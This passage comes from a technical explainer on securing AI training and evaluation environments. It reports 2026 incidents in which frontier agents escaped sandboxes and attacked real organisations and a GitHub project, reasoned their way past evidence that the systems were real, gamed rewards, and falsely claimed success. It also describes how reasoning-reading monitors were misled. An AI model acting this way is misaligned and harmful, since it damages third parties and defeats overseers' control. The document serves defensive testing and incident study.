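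Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic had not found the incidents sooner because it generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact.

The six runs came from 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. This is a minimum, because the search for relevant transcripts missed some. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found another set of runs with internet access. It contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million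 flagged. The review found no other case of similar or greater severity. It now seems unlikely that many incidents this serious remain undetected, though Claude may have misjudged some transcripts, and the count excludes milder violations.

The total behind the 1 in 23,500 figure includes every run in which Anthropic thought internet access was possible. Many of those agents may never have found a connection or needed one, so the figure is not the chance that an agent with an open connection will attack a third party.

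In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", blaming the test set-up more than the models' conduct. In September it partly withdrew that judgement because it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made little difference to its actions, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Anthropic now attributes the attacks to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Even the research model that stopped may have done so by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

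Anthropic's pre-release audits had found no signs of misbehaviour this severe. Its testers had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved using only the permitted targets, but they have now added one. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so the improvement may not carry over to real systems.

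The same bias can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this behaviour. OpenAI's monitoring examines actions as well as reasoning, but it could still fail in the same way if it gives the reasoning too much weight.

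Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to certain rules. By default, the test must run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and testers must verify this before each evaluation. They should first have the model try to escape, offline and under close supervision. They must confirm that the task has a solution, monitor the run live, and end it if the agent leaves the permitted scope.

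Prompts now have to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if someone misconfigures the network. "You do not have internet access" would then be false and would give the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

### The AISI test

AISI's case differs because no network boundary failed. AISI had opened the connection to measure the most that Mythos 5 could do. Between 25 and 28 July, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, Infobae reports. In the run described in most detail, the model failed to reach its simulated target and mistook an unrelated GitHub project for part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project, then used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused twice, and the run ended only because it ran out of time.

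Anthropic later replayed the transcript from a point before the attack. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Adding a warning about harm to real people before the attack began cut Mythos 5's rate to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model abandoned it in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. Testers can therefore reduce the risk by setting a clear limit at the start, but they can't count on the agent to reconsider later.

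Kumari also mentions a similar incident with Meta's Muse Spark, and notes AISI's finding that other models had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulated tests. By the end of August, METR (2026) had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in its own evaluations, but this was based on an initial scan, and Anthropic's initial scan had missed an incident.

### The dispute over causes

Claude got online because its environments were poorly configured, and Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if those environments had been isolated as intended. Poor configuration explains less about OpenAI's July incident, in which agents exploited unknown flaws, and nothing about AISI's, in which the connection was deliberate. It also doesn't explain why an agent with internet access would attack a stranger.

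OpenAI emphasises its agents' new capabilities. They found unreported flaws and combined them faster than its defences had allowed for, and controls that had contained weaker models no longer worked. But causing harm didn't require great skill. Claude got into real organisations through weak passwords and unprotected services, and the attack on Hugging Face began with credentials that people had left in public. OpenAI also describes its incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. However, agents had misused the same package server in separate training runs in May, so the combination was less rare than OpenAI's description suggests.

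There is better evidence that training played a part. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one training task, an agent had to set a particular time for a post on a simulated website, but the interface had no way to do this. The agent took control of the machine to change the time and earned a reward for it. Broken tasks also mattered during evaluation. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

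Anthropic had similar trouble with its training environments. It froze changes to them for about a month in April, well before the July disclosures, and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as rewarding cheating or containing broken tasks. Anthropic later deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The company's production models did not misbehave to the same degree. These results make the training explanation credible but do not prove it for Mythos 5. Anthropic found no single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and the behaviour did not become more common during training.

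METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned remedies would address the cause, The Decoder reports. METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and a wide range of transcripts. Two other METR publications on Anthropic do not settle these questions about training and remedies. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the Risk Report. A METR study published on 5 November concerns Anthropic's use of AI in its own research and is separate from the incident investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

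OpenAI's best-documented failure was its slow response. If staff had stopped the evaluation on 27 June and kept it off until they had replaced the package server, the agents would not have reached Hugging Face by that route in July. Anthropic's problem came at an earlier stage, because it had no alert to respond to.

These explanations are compatible, and a developer who acts on only one of them will probably have further incidents. Correcting a firewall rule doesn't change a model that has learned to look for ways round obstacles, and better training can't be relied on to make an open connection safe. An agent's instructions also matter. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software.

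### Disconnected tests and their limits

The incidents strengthened the case for running dangerous tests entirely offline, as the NCSC recommends for particularly high-risk work. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving frontier training and evaluation to offline environments. Anthropic now runs cyber evaluations without internet access by default, but argues that some tests need outside resources. It will allow a connection for a pre-release model if both it and the tester can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its declared scope. AISI's experience suggests that this condition is hard to meet, because the intervention has to come early and from outside the model.

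Cutting off internet access can also make tasks impossible to solve as intended, which can push agents to look for a way out of the sandbox. On 8 May, one of OpenAI's agents had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online. It had no internet access, so it tried to compromise the package server to get them. To disconnect such tasks safely, developers need to supply the files or remove the tasks, but OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

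Stored copies of web pages solve only part of the problem. OpenAI now limits high-risk workloads to a cached internet service, which they can use only when a specific task requires it. Such a cache needs as much scrutiny as the package server, because in late May agents used OpenAI's existing web cache, provided for browsing tasks, to create a repository on Hugging Face.

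## How are the sandbox and the software around a model tested?

OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before its agents escaped in July 2026. They got out through unreported flaws in the package service, which the sandbox had to be able to reach, so testing the sandbox alone would have missed those flaws. A developer has to check that the boundary works as intended and look for flaws in the software on either side of it, and conventional security testing suits both.

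### Auditing the configuration

A configuration audit compares a sandbox's settings with a written list of requirements. For the coding agent, it might check that every container uses the intended runtime, that no host folder is writable and that all traffic goes through the proxy. It is quick enough to run before every task. It should examine the final settings, after defaults and overrides have taken effect, because a custom file can undo a default restriction.

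Auditing a system's settings does not show whether they are enforced. LatticeFlow's *Egress Control (Claude Managed Agent)* is an automatic check that scores an agent's environment 1 if its network settings restrict outbound traffic to an allow-list and 0 if they don't. According to its documentation, the check does not verify enforcement while the agent runs, so an environment could score 1 even if its firewall did not apply the setting.

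The requirements themselves may also be wrong. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in his survey assumed an honest policy author, and none dealt with mistakes in writing the policy. When Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, it found various misconfigurations that models had made use of, though none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox. It found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. Anthropic uses automated review to check changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect, which may catch some of these mistakes.

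### Probing from inside

A probe is a small program that runs where the agent's code would run and tries to do what the rules forbid. One example, *sandbox-probe* from the security consultancy ControlPlane, runs a series of tasks inside a sandbox and reports which of the machine's resources it could reach. A faster mode skips some large folders, so it can miss connections there. ControlPlane also runs the probe regularly on agent products to see how their sandboxes change. The tool does not protect against an agent intercepting and rewriting the report, so a team should be wary of results that the agent itself passes on.

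Anthropic and Irregular both believed that their test machines were offline. Sending one outgoing request from each environment before the first run would probably have exposed the open connection. Anthropic lists careful validation of all internet access paths among the measures that could have revealed the problem sooner.

### Testing one invariant

One invariant is that the coding agent's sandbox can download approved packages from the internal mirror and exchange data with nothing else. To test this, the team sets up a server on the public internet and runs a probe inside the sandbox that tries to contact the server. Each attempt carries a unique code, so the team can tell from the server's log which route a request took.

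The log is a better basis than the probe's error messages for deciding whether the sandbox passed the test. A firewall might let a request out and block only the reply. The probe would then report a failed connection even though data had left the sandbox.

| Attempt from inside the sandbox | Correct result | Meaning of a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Download an approved package | The download succeeds | The network may simply be down, so the other results prove little |
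| Contact the outside server directly | Nothing arrives | The sandbox has a direct route to the internet |
| Look up an internet name that only the team's own name server can answer | No query arrives | Name lookups can carry data out |
| Ask the mirror for a package that exists only on the outside server | The mirror refuses and the server receives nothing | The mirror fetches from the internet on the sandbox's behalf |
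| Store a file on the mirror | The mirror refuses | Agents can leave one another messages |
| Contact another sandbox | Nothing arrives | Runs can interfere with each other |

The team should also run the whole test on a copy of the sandbox with one rule removed. If the test still passes, the probe for that rule is broken.

The team should repeat the test after every change to the firewall, the mirror or the sandbox image, and again before each run. A failure should stop the run from starting. Environments change quickly, and OpenAI notes that gaps often come from human error or from several unrelated changes that combine over days or weeks. Someone may also change a system without realising that it matters for security.

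The sandbox needs to be checked during long runs. If the test probe runs inside the agent's sandbox, the agent may notice it or tamper with it. Running the probe in a second, matching sandbox avoids this, but won't reveal anything the agent has changed in its own sandbox. The team also needs to monitor traffic at the proxy, which both sandboxes use.

A probe tries only the routes its author thought of. After OpenAI rebuilt its package service on 6 July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. About 35 hours after those attempts, an agent succeeded. A probe that repeated only the failed requests could have kept passing while the agent was online.

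OpenAI's approach is to have its own agents keep trying to break its invariants. As of its August report, the company was still developing the tools for this, and its existing security teams were doing the initial assessments. Its agents' escapes during the later training pause suggest that the method finds flaws, and also show how much the earlier testing had missed.

### Credentials that raise an alarm

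A planted credential is a fake password or access key that opens nothing of value. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so any attempt is a strong sign of trouble. Security teams have long hidden such decoys in company networks, and OpenAI says it is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research environment.

For the coding agent, a team might put one fake key in a configuration file outside the project folder and another in the storage of a neighbouring run. If the agent's code presents the neighbour's key to any service, the team learns that someone used it and which boundary failed. In a sealed network, the firewall may block a decoy's alert if it is sent through an outside website, so the team needs an internal service that recognises the key.

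The method would suit the behaviour seen in July, when agents collected credentials and shared them on a message board. It would not detect an agent that causes harm without using a credential, and a capable agent may recognise a decoy. In a hacking exercise, the agent may reasonably think that a key it finds is part of the puzzle, so the team has to check where the agent used the key before deciding what the alarm means.

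If every alarm during training ends the run and takes away the model's reward, the model may learn to avoid the alarm without giving up the behaviour that triggers it. Anthropic built a live classifier to catch escape attempts, and modified the version for its reinforcement-learning environments to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.

### Asking a model to break out

Anthropic asks outside testers to run an escape test before an evaluation. The model examines the sandbox's configuration and then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic recommends running this test inside a second sandbox. It also recommends spending a long time on the test, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, and a rare escape will probably happen in one of them.

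SandboxEscapeBench, a public benchmark from AISI and the University of Oxford, uses the same nested arrangement. The model works in a container inside a virtual machine, and it succeeds if it reads a file that should be accessible only from the virtual machine. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that, within months, the best models went from succeeding in about half of attempts to solving every public task at least once. The two results are not directly comparable, because the later models had 100 million tokens (units of text) per attempt instead of 2.5 million, and solving a task once is easier than solving it every time. The benchmark also tests only known weaknesses that the researchers introduced on purpose, so it does not measure how often a model would escape from a well-configured and fully patched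 sandbox.

The researchers also found flaws in their own outer sandbox. Models reached the target file in four unintended ways, two of which relied on the virtual machine's default login details. The team disabled password logins and replaced the default keys. An outer sandbox needs testing before anyone relies on it to catch escapes from the inner one.

### A score for sandboxes

Developers choosing between products would like to compare them without running all these tests on each. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* (March 2026) proposes scoring seven layers: isolation of the code, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over the agent's actions, and logging. It rates each layer from 0 to 4 for strength and from 0 to 3 for granularity, which measures how finely an operator can set the rules. It also records which platforms a product runs on.

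At strength 1, the code inside the sandbox can ignore the control. At strength 2, software enforces the control and the code inside can't bypass it, but an operator could change it. At strength 3, the kernel enforces the control and nobody can undo it during the run. At strength 4, the thing being protected isn't in the sandbox at all.

E2B, a company that rents out cloud sandboxes, scores 4 for code isolation because it uses Firecracker microVMs. It scores only 1 for credentials, because the agent can read any secrets it receives. Under the scheme, a product addresses data theft only if it scores at least 2 for files, network and credentials. E2B scores 4, 2 and 1, so it fails. It passes when combined with Warden, a policy tool that scores 2 for credentials, because a combination takes the higher score at each layer.

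This helps to find a missing control. The taxonomy's author says the most common arrangement is a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, and that it gives a false sense of security. But the scores have had little validation. The first version covers 26 products and is still under community review. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, says that nearly every score came from documentation, without hands-on testing. The project includes a probe for checking the claims, but he had not yet used it.

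He tried to score OpenAI's July environment from public disclosures but mostly could not. He scored the network boundary at about 2, which is high enough to meet the data-theft rule, even though that boundary failed. A strength score describes the kind of control in place and can't reveal an unknown flaw in it. Taking the higher score when products are combined is also optimistic, because it assumes the stronger control covers every route the weaker one leaves open.

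The same article notes that the scheme has no layer for responses to a containment failure, such as an emergency shutdown, and doesn't score how quickly an alert reaches a person. Measuring alert speed would still not cover cases where staff receive an accurate alert and let the run continue, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

### Flaws in agents, harnesses and data loaders

Testers find the same kinds of flaws in evaluation harnesses, agent programs and serving tools as in other software. Rashidi confirmed two in Claude Code, both since patched. One could let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the project, and the other could send out the user's API keys before that point. A simple regression test for both is to open a hostile project, leave the trust prompt unanswered, and check that no project code runs and no data is sent out.

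In 2026 the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin added a category for coding agents. Entrants had to cross a security boundary during normal use of the product, and persuading the model to say something forbidden did not count. They demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, although several attempts against Claude Code and Codex used flaws the vendors already knew about.

The SandboxEval test suite checks harnesses in a similar way. According to Rashidi, it tests an open-source evaluation framework for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access while running code written by a model. For serving tools, a team can fuzz the part that reads incoming requests and check that ordinary users cannot access the management functions.

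Data loaders, the programs that open datasets and prepare them for use, routinely receive files from strangers. Two flaws in Hugging Face's dataset service were central to the July attack. One, in how the service handled a common file format for numerical data, let agents extract credentials from its servers, and the other let them run commands there. A loader should therefore run in its own sandbox, without valuable credentials, even when the files supposedly contain only data.

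### Fuzzing machine-learning frameworks

Frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow supply the mathematical operations that developers use to build models. These operations are harder to fuzz than a program that accepts any file. A function that multiplies two matrices, for example, needs the second to have as many rows as the first has columns. Random data almost always breaks a rule like this, so the function rejects it before reaching the code where a bug might be.

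Researchers have tried several ways to produce valid inputs. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) cites earlier fuzzers that extract the rules from a function's documentation or reuse examples from open-source programs. *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation* (2025) examines another approach, which is to start with a working model and change its structure.

Coverage-guided fuzzing records which parts of the code each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach new code and changes them slightly to reach more. For a framework, every function first needs a test harness, a small program that turns the fuzzer's raw bytes into valid arguments. Writing thousands of harnesses by hand would take too long. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*, Qin, Naziri and Ai (2025) used a language model to generate them for 1,151 PyTorch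 functions and 662 TensorFlow functions. Their tool produced inputs up to 1,182 times as fast as earlier tools, though in some comparisons it was no faster. It found 42 previously unknown bugs, eight of which developers had fixed when the study appeared.

A crash is the easiest bug to recognise. A function that rejects a bad input with a clear error message is working properly. Silent bugs, where the function returns a wrong answer without an error, need a better oracle (a way to tell whether a result is correct). One method is to run the same calculation on two frameworks, or on a processor and a graphics chip (GPU), and compare the results.

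Small differences between results are normal, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can change the result. In the standard 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. GPUs often add numbers in a different order from ordinary processors. Testers set a tolerance and report a bug only when two results differ by more than that. Raising the tolerance reduces false alarms but can hide real errors.

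*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) describes TransFuzz, a tool that extracts patterns from known PyTorch bugs, finds other functions that do similar work, and has a language model write tests to check them for the same mistake. The model then reviews the reasoning and the test's behaviour to filter out false alarms. TransFuzz found 31 silent bugs and 25 crashes in PyTorch, and another 23 crashes in TensorFlow and Huawei's MindSpore.

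Only 12 of these 79 bugs have CVE numbers, which identify security vulnerabilities in a public catalogue. Some others may get them later, but most framework bugs do not give an attacker a way in. They still matter to developers because a silent error can corrupt a training run or a safety measurement.

### Model files that run code

Many models come in files that use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, and the instructions can call other functions, so loading a stranger's file is much like running a stranger's program. OpenAI's package service had a related flaw. It rebuilt objects from a package file before checking that this was safe, which let agents run code on the server.

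Safer formats such as safetensors contain no instructions to run. A safetensors file holds the names, shapes and values of a model's weights, so the loader only has to copy numbers into memory. Converting an old model requires loading its pickle file once, which a team should do in a sandbox. Some models also need custom Python code, which can be malicious whatever format the weights use. The program that reads the file can also have flaws, like those in Hugging Face's dataset service. Where conversion isn't practical, a restricted loader can accept pickle files but permit only a short list of object types, though it will refuse some harmless models that use other types.

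A scanner looks for dangerous instructions in a file, usually without loading it. It can miss a malicious file or flag a harmless one, and false alarms matter more when malicious files are rarer. Suppose 100 of a million files are malicious, and a scanner catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will raise 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Because fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, staff will probably start to ignore them. A scanner that searches for a list of known dangerous functions also has the same weakness as a forbidden-command list, because an attacker can look for a dangerous function that isn't on it.

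Some scanners run a suspicious file to see what it does. This can reveal more, but the scanner then needs protection too. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 broke into a security company, which lost its credentials when its malware scanner installed the model's malicious package. The scanner apparently treated packages from that registry as safe to install.

A publisher can sign a model by computing a hash of each file and signing the list of hashes with a private key. The user then checks the files against the list before loading them. A valid signature shows that the files haven't changed since someone with the key signed them, but they could already have been harmful at that point, for example if the weights contained a backdoor.

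In another part of OpenAI's incident, agents replaced the contents of a trusted container image in the package service's cache without changing its name. A system that required the original hash would have rejected the altered image. OpenAI found no evidence that any other run used it.

Signatures can be trusted only if the signing key is secure. On 13 July, agents obtained the key that OpenAI's package service used to sign administrator credentials. Six days later, agents in a separate run found key material left behind by the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. Developers should keep the keys for signing models on a separate system that training and evaluation jobs cannot reach, and replace them after any suspected theft.

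A careful developer would use safe formats, signatures and scanners together. Safe formats come first because they remove a class of attack without anyone having to recognise a malicious file. Signatures then protect approved files from later changes. Scanners are most useful for the old files and accompanying code that remain.

### AI-assisted bug finding

Much of this testing now takes less human effort because of language models. They write fuzzing harnesses that researchers once wrote by hand, and agents can now search for flaws and confirm them on their own. Marchand and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, CyberGym, in which agents discovered 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. Anthropic has used its models to look for weaknesses in its training and evaluation sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview.

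The July incident led to repairs in Artifactory, the package service OpenAI formerly used. The programmer Willison (2026) noticed that the release notes for a new version listed eight CVEs credited to OpenAI. The repairs also protect other companies that use Artifactory, provided they install the update.

An AI tester's reports still need checking. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly claimed success in 86.7% of its failed attempts on SandboxEscapeBench, while Claude Opus 4.5 never did. Developers can guard against false reports by accepting a report only when a separate program reproduces the flaw, much as an attempt on the benchmark counts as a success only if the model submits the contents of the target file.

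Finding flaws faster also puts pressure on the people who fix them. A volunteer project may take months to deal with the many reports an agent produced overnight. Attackers can use the same tools in the meantime, so a developer may need to isolate or switch off a vulnerable service before a patch exists.

### Dependencies, GPU code and abandoned research code

A training system may depend on hundreds of packages, some of which change every day. A test result applies only to the versions the team tested. Freezing those versions keeps the result valid but blocks security fixes. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's machines through a kernel flaw that was already public. A reasonable compromise is to update a copy of the environment first, repeat the invariant and regression tests there, and deploy the update quickly if they pass, though urgent patches leave little time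 for this.

GPU code is hard to test. Tests on an ordinary processor don't exercise it, and large fuzzing campaigns on GPUs take expensive machines away from training. A GPU also works in parallel with the main program, so an error may appear well after the operation that caused it. Using a GPU makes isolation harder too, because the container usually sends requests to a large driver in the host's kernel, and a flaw there could expose the whole machine.

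Research code often has no maintainer. A benchmark or data-processing script may come from a student who has since left the university, so a tester who finds a flaw has nobody to report it to. The developer can take over the code, replace it or keep using it in a tightly restricted sandbox. Taking over every script would take a lot of work, so much of this code will keep its flaws, and the sandbox has to limit the damage they can cause.

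## How are models tested against adversarial inputs?

Testers attack a trained model by searching for inputs that make it give a wrong answer or do something its developer has forbidden. A fuzzer similarly searches for inputs that crash a program, but a successful attack on a model doesn't cause a crash, so testers have to decide in advance what counts as a success. Researchers first worked out how to do this for image classifiers, where success is simple enough to define with a formula.

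### The formal test for classifiers

Suppose a classifier f correctly gives an image x the label y. The tester looks for a change δ that is too small to matter to a person but makes the classifier choose a different label. The usual method is to maximise the model's loss L, a number that rises as the model becomes less confident in the correct label:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over every δ whose size is at most ε

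The attacker may change an input only up to a limit, ε, under a chosen measure of the change's size. CIFAR-10, a standard test set, contains small colour photographs, each stored as 3,072 numbers. In the most common test, the attacker may change every number by up to 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Researchers write this limit as ℓ∞ = 8/255, where ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single number. Another common measure, ℓ2, is the straight-line distance between the original image and the altered one.

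Small changes can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. An attacker who moves every number by 8/255 in the harmful direction shifts the total by about 0.96, although each number contributes only about 0.0003.

The tester finds the harmful direction in a real network by computing the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a slight change in each number in the image. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most popular search method, takes a step that increases the loss, brings the image back within the limit if it has exceeded it, and repeats. The method requires access to the model's weights, which a developer testing its own model has.

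The main result is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model labels correctly and for which the attack finds no change that causes a mistake. This is an upper limit on the model's true robustness, since a better attack might find changes that this one missed.

### Defences that passed weak tests

In the late 2010s, researchers proposed many defences that seemed to stop gradient-based attacks, but most soon failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. These defences kept gradients from usefully guiding the search for harmful inputs, but the inputs still existed.

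For example, a defence might clean up each image with an operation that has no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the operation normally but calculated the gradient as if it left the image unchanged. This approximation was accurate enough for the search to work again. Against defences that altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations. They completely circumvented six of the seven defences and partly circumvented the other.

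They also described signs of a broken test. An attack with no limit on how much it can change an image should always succeed, since it can replace the whole image. If it fails, the attack is faulty. Something is also wrong if an attacker without the model's weights does better than one who has them. These checks take little effort and serve the same purpose as removing a firewall rule to see whether a sandbox test detects the change.

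Adversarial training held up much better. In this method, the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to label the altered images correctly. A well-known version from 2018 still labeled 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack in Athalye and colleagues' tests.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks designed to make it harder to run a weak test by accident. The tester has no settings to choose. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these also replaces the standard loss, whose gradient can be almost zero when a model is extremely confident. The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as broken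 if any of the four attacks succeeds.

Combining attacks matters because a single attack can greatly overestimate a model's robustness. One model had 79.67% robust accuracy against the attack with the standard loss, but only 40.22% against the full AutoAttack suite. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight, including one that fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

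Croce and Hein recommend their AutoAttack suite as the minimum test for any new defence. It does not replace an adaptive attack, which a tester designs around the particular defence. Even adaptive testing is sometimes not thorough enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the team concluded that nobody can automate this kind of testing.

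### The latest figures

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each model's AutoAttack result alongside the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated for it. The table shows the two highest-ranked models for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The figures for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) and use a limit of 4/255 instead of 8/255.

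| Test set and model | Accuracy on ordinary images | AutoAttack robust accuracy | Lowest known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, second (MeanSparse) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100, first | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, second (MeanSparse) | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, highest AutoAttack result (MeanSparse) | 78.80% | 62.12% | Not given |

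These figures are much higher than the 44.04% that the adversarial training of 2018 scores under AutoAttack, and the zero that an ordinary CIFAR-10 model scores. But the best CIFAR-10 model still fails on more than a quarter of the images. Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so progress may have slowed, or researchers may have moved to other problems.

Adaptive attacks still change the rankings. MeanSparse, a technique that modifies a model after adversarial training, would rank first on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 if AutoAttack were the only test. An attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered its scores by two to three points, which put it second on both. The top ImageNet model also uses MeanSparse, so its score of 62.12% is probably too high.

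Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared robust ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same architecture and found them 8.5 points less accurate on average. The most robust model was 12.2 points behind the best ordinary model of any design. A developer who uses a robust model accepts lower accuracy on the great majority of images, which nobody has tampered with. That helps to explain why a company might leave its image model undefended and try to limit the damage in other ways.

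### Certified robustness

Attacks can expose a model's weaknesses, but their failure doesn't prove that the model is robust. A certificate proves that no change to the input within a stated size can alter the model's answer.

Randomised smoothing produces such certificates for almost any classifier. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and returns the label that the classifier chooses most often. Suppose there are two possible labels, and a noisy copy receives the winning one with probability p. The result of the vote then stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 size below

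R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius R is about 0.64.

The formula is easiest to understand if the boundary between the two labels is flat and lies at distance d from the image. A noisy copy gets the wrong label only if the noise moves it more than d towards the boundary. The share of copies that stay on the right side is Φ(d/σ), so if that share is p, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away. An attacker who moves the image that far puts it on the boundary, where the vote is tied. It can be proved that no other boundary with the same p lets a shorter move overturn the vote, so the guarantee holds however complicated the classifier is.

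A radius of 0.64 is fairly small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker spreads the change evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, each value can change by about 3 steps out of 255. The standard test allows 8 steps, which amounts to an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, so this certificate would not cover the full range of allowed changes. A larger σ can widen the radius, but heavy noise also hides details the classifier needs.

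The certificate guarantees only that the model's answer will not change, even if that answer was wrong. It also does not cover a rotated photograph or a sticker on a road sign, because these usually change the image by far more than R. The tester has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and each image can take thousands of runs.

Other methods certify a network by calculation, without random noise. If a model has also been attacked, its true robust accuracy must lie between the certified figure and its accuracy under attack. Croce and Hein tested a model for recognising handwritten digits that had a certified robust accuracy of 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy only to 93.96%. An undiscovered attack of the permitted size could therefore lower that figure by at most 0.64 percentage points. Certified models perform worse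 on harder images. One CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a certified robust accuracy of 32.24%, but it labels only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly.

### Altered images against commercial models

Adversarial images are a more practical concern now that models answer questions about images. Few attackers gain much by making a classifier mislabel a photograph, so for years critics could reasonably dismiss such attacks as a laboratory curiosity. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used PGD to alter images so that publicly available image models misread them. They then tested the images on commercial models whose weights they did not have, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

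Zhang and colleagues tested six models with hundreds of attacks meant either to make a model misidentify a person or to get unsuitable images past a content filter. Success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across the models. The researchers used old techniques to show how little skill an attacker needs. They treat their rates as lower limits because a real attacker could try several images in private and publish only one that worked.

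Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not prevent this attack, because the model is following its rules when it gives an honest answer about an image it has misread. The attack is also limited because it works only through the misread image. The researchers concluded that no altered image would be enough to make Grok announce a celebrity's death if the model could check the news and the attacker did not control the question. An agent that works from screenshots relies on similar image recognition, so its developer should test it with altered images as well as hostile text.

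### Defining an attacker for a language model

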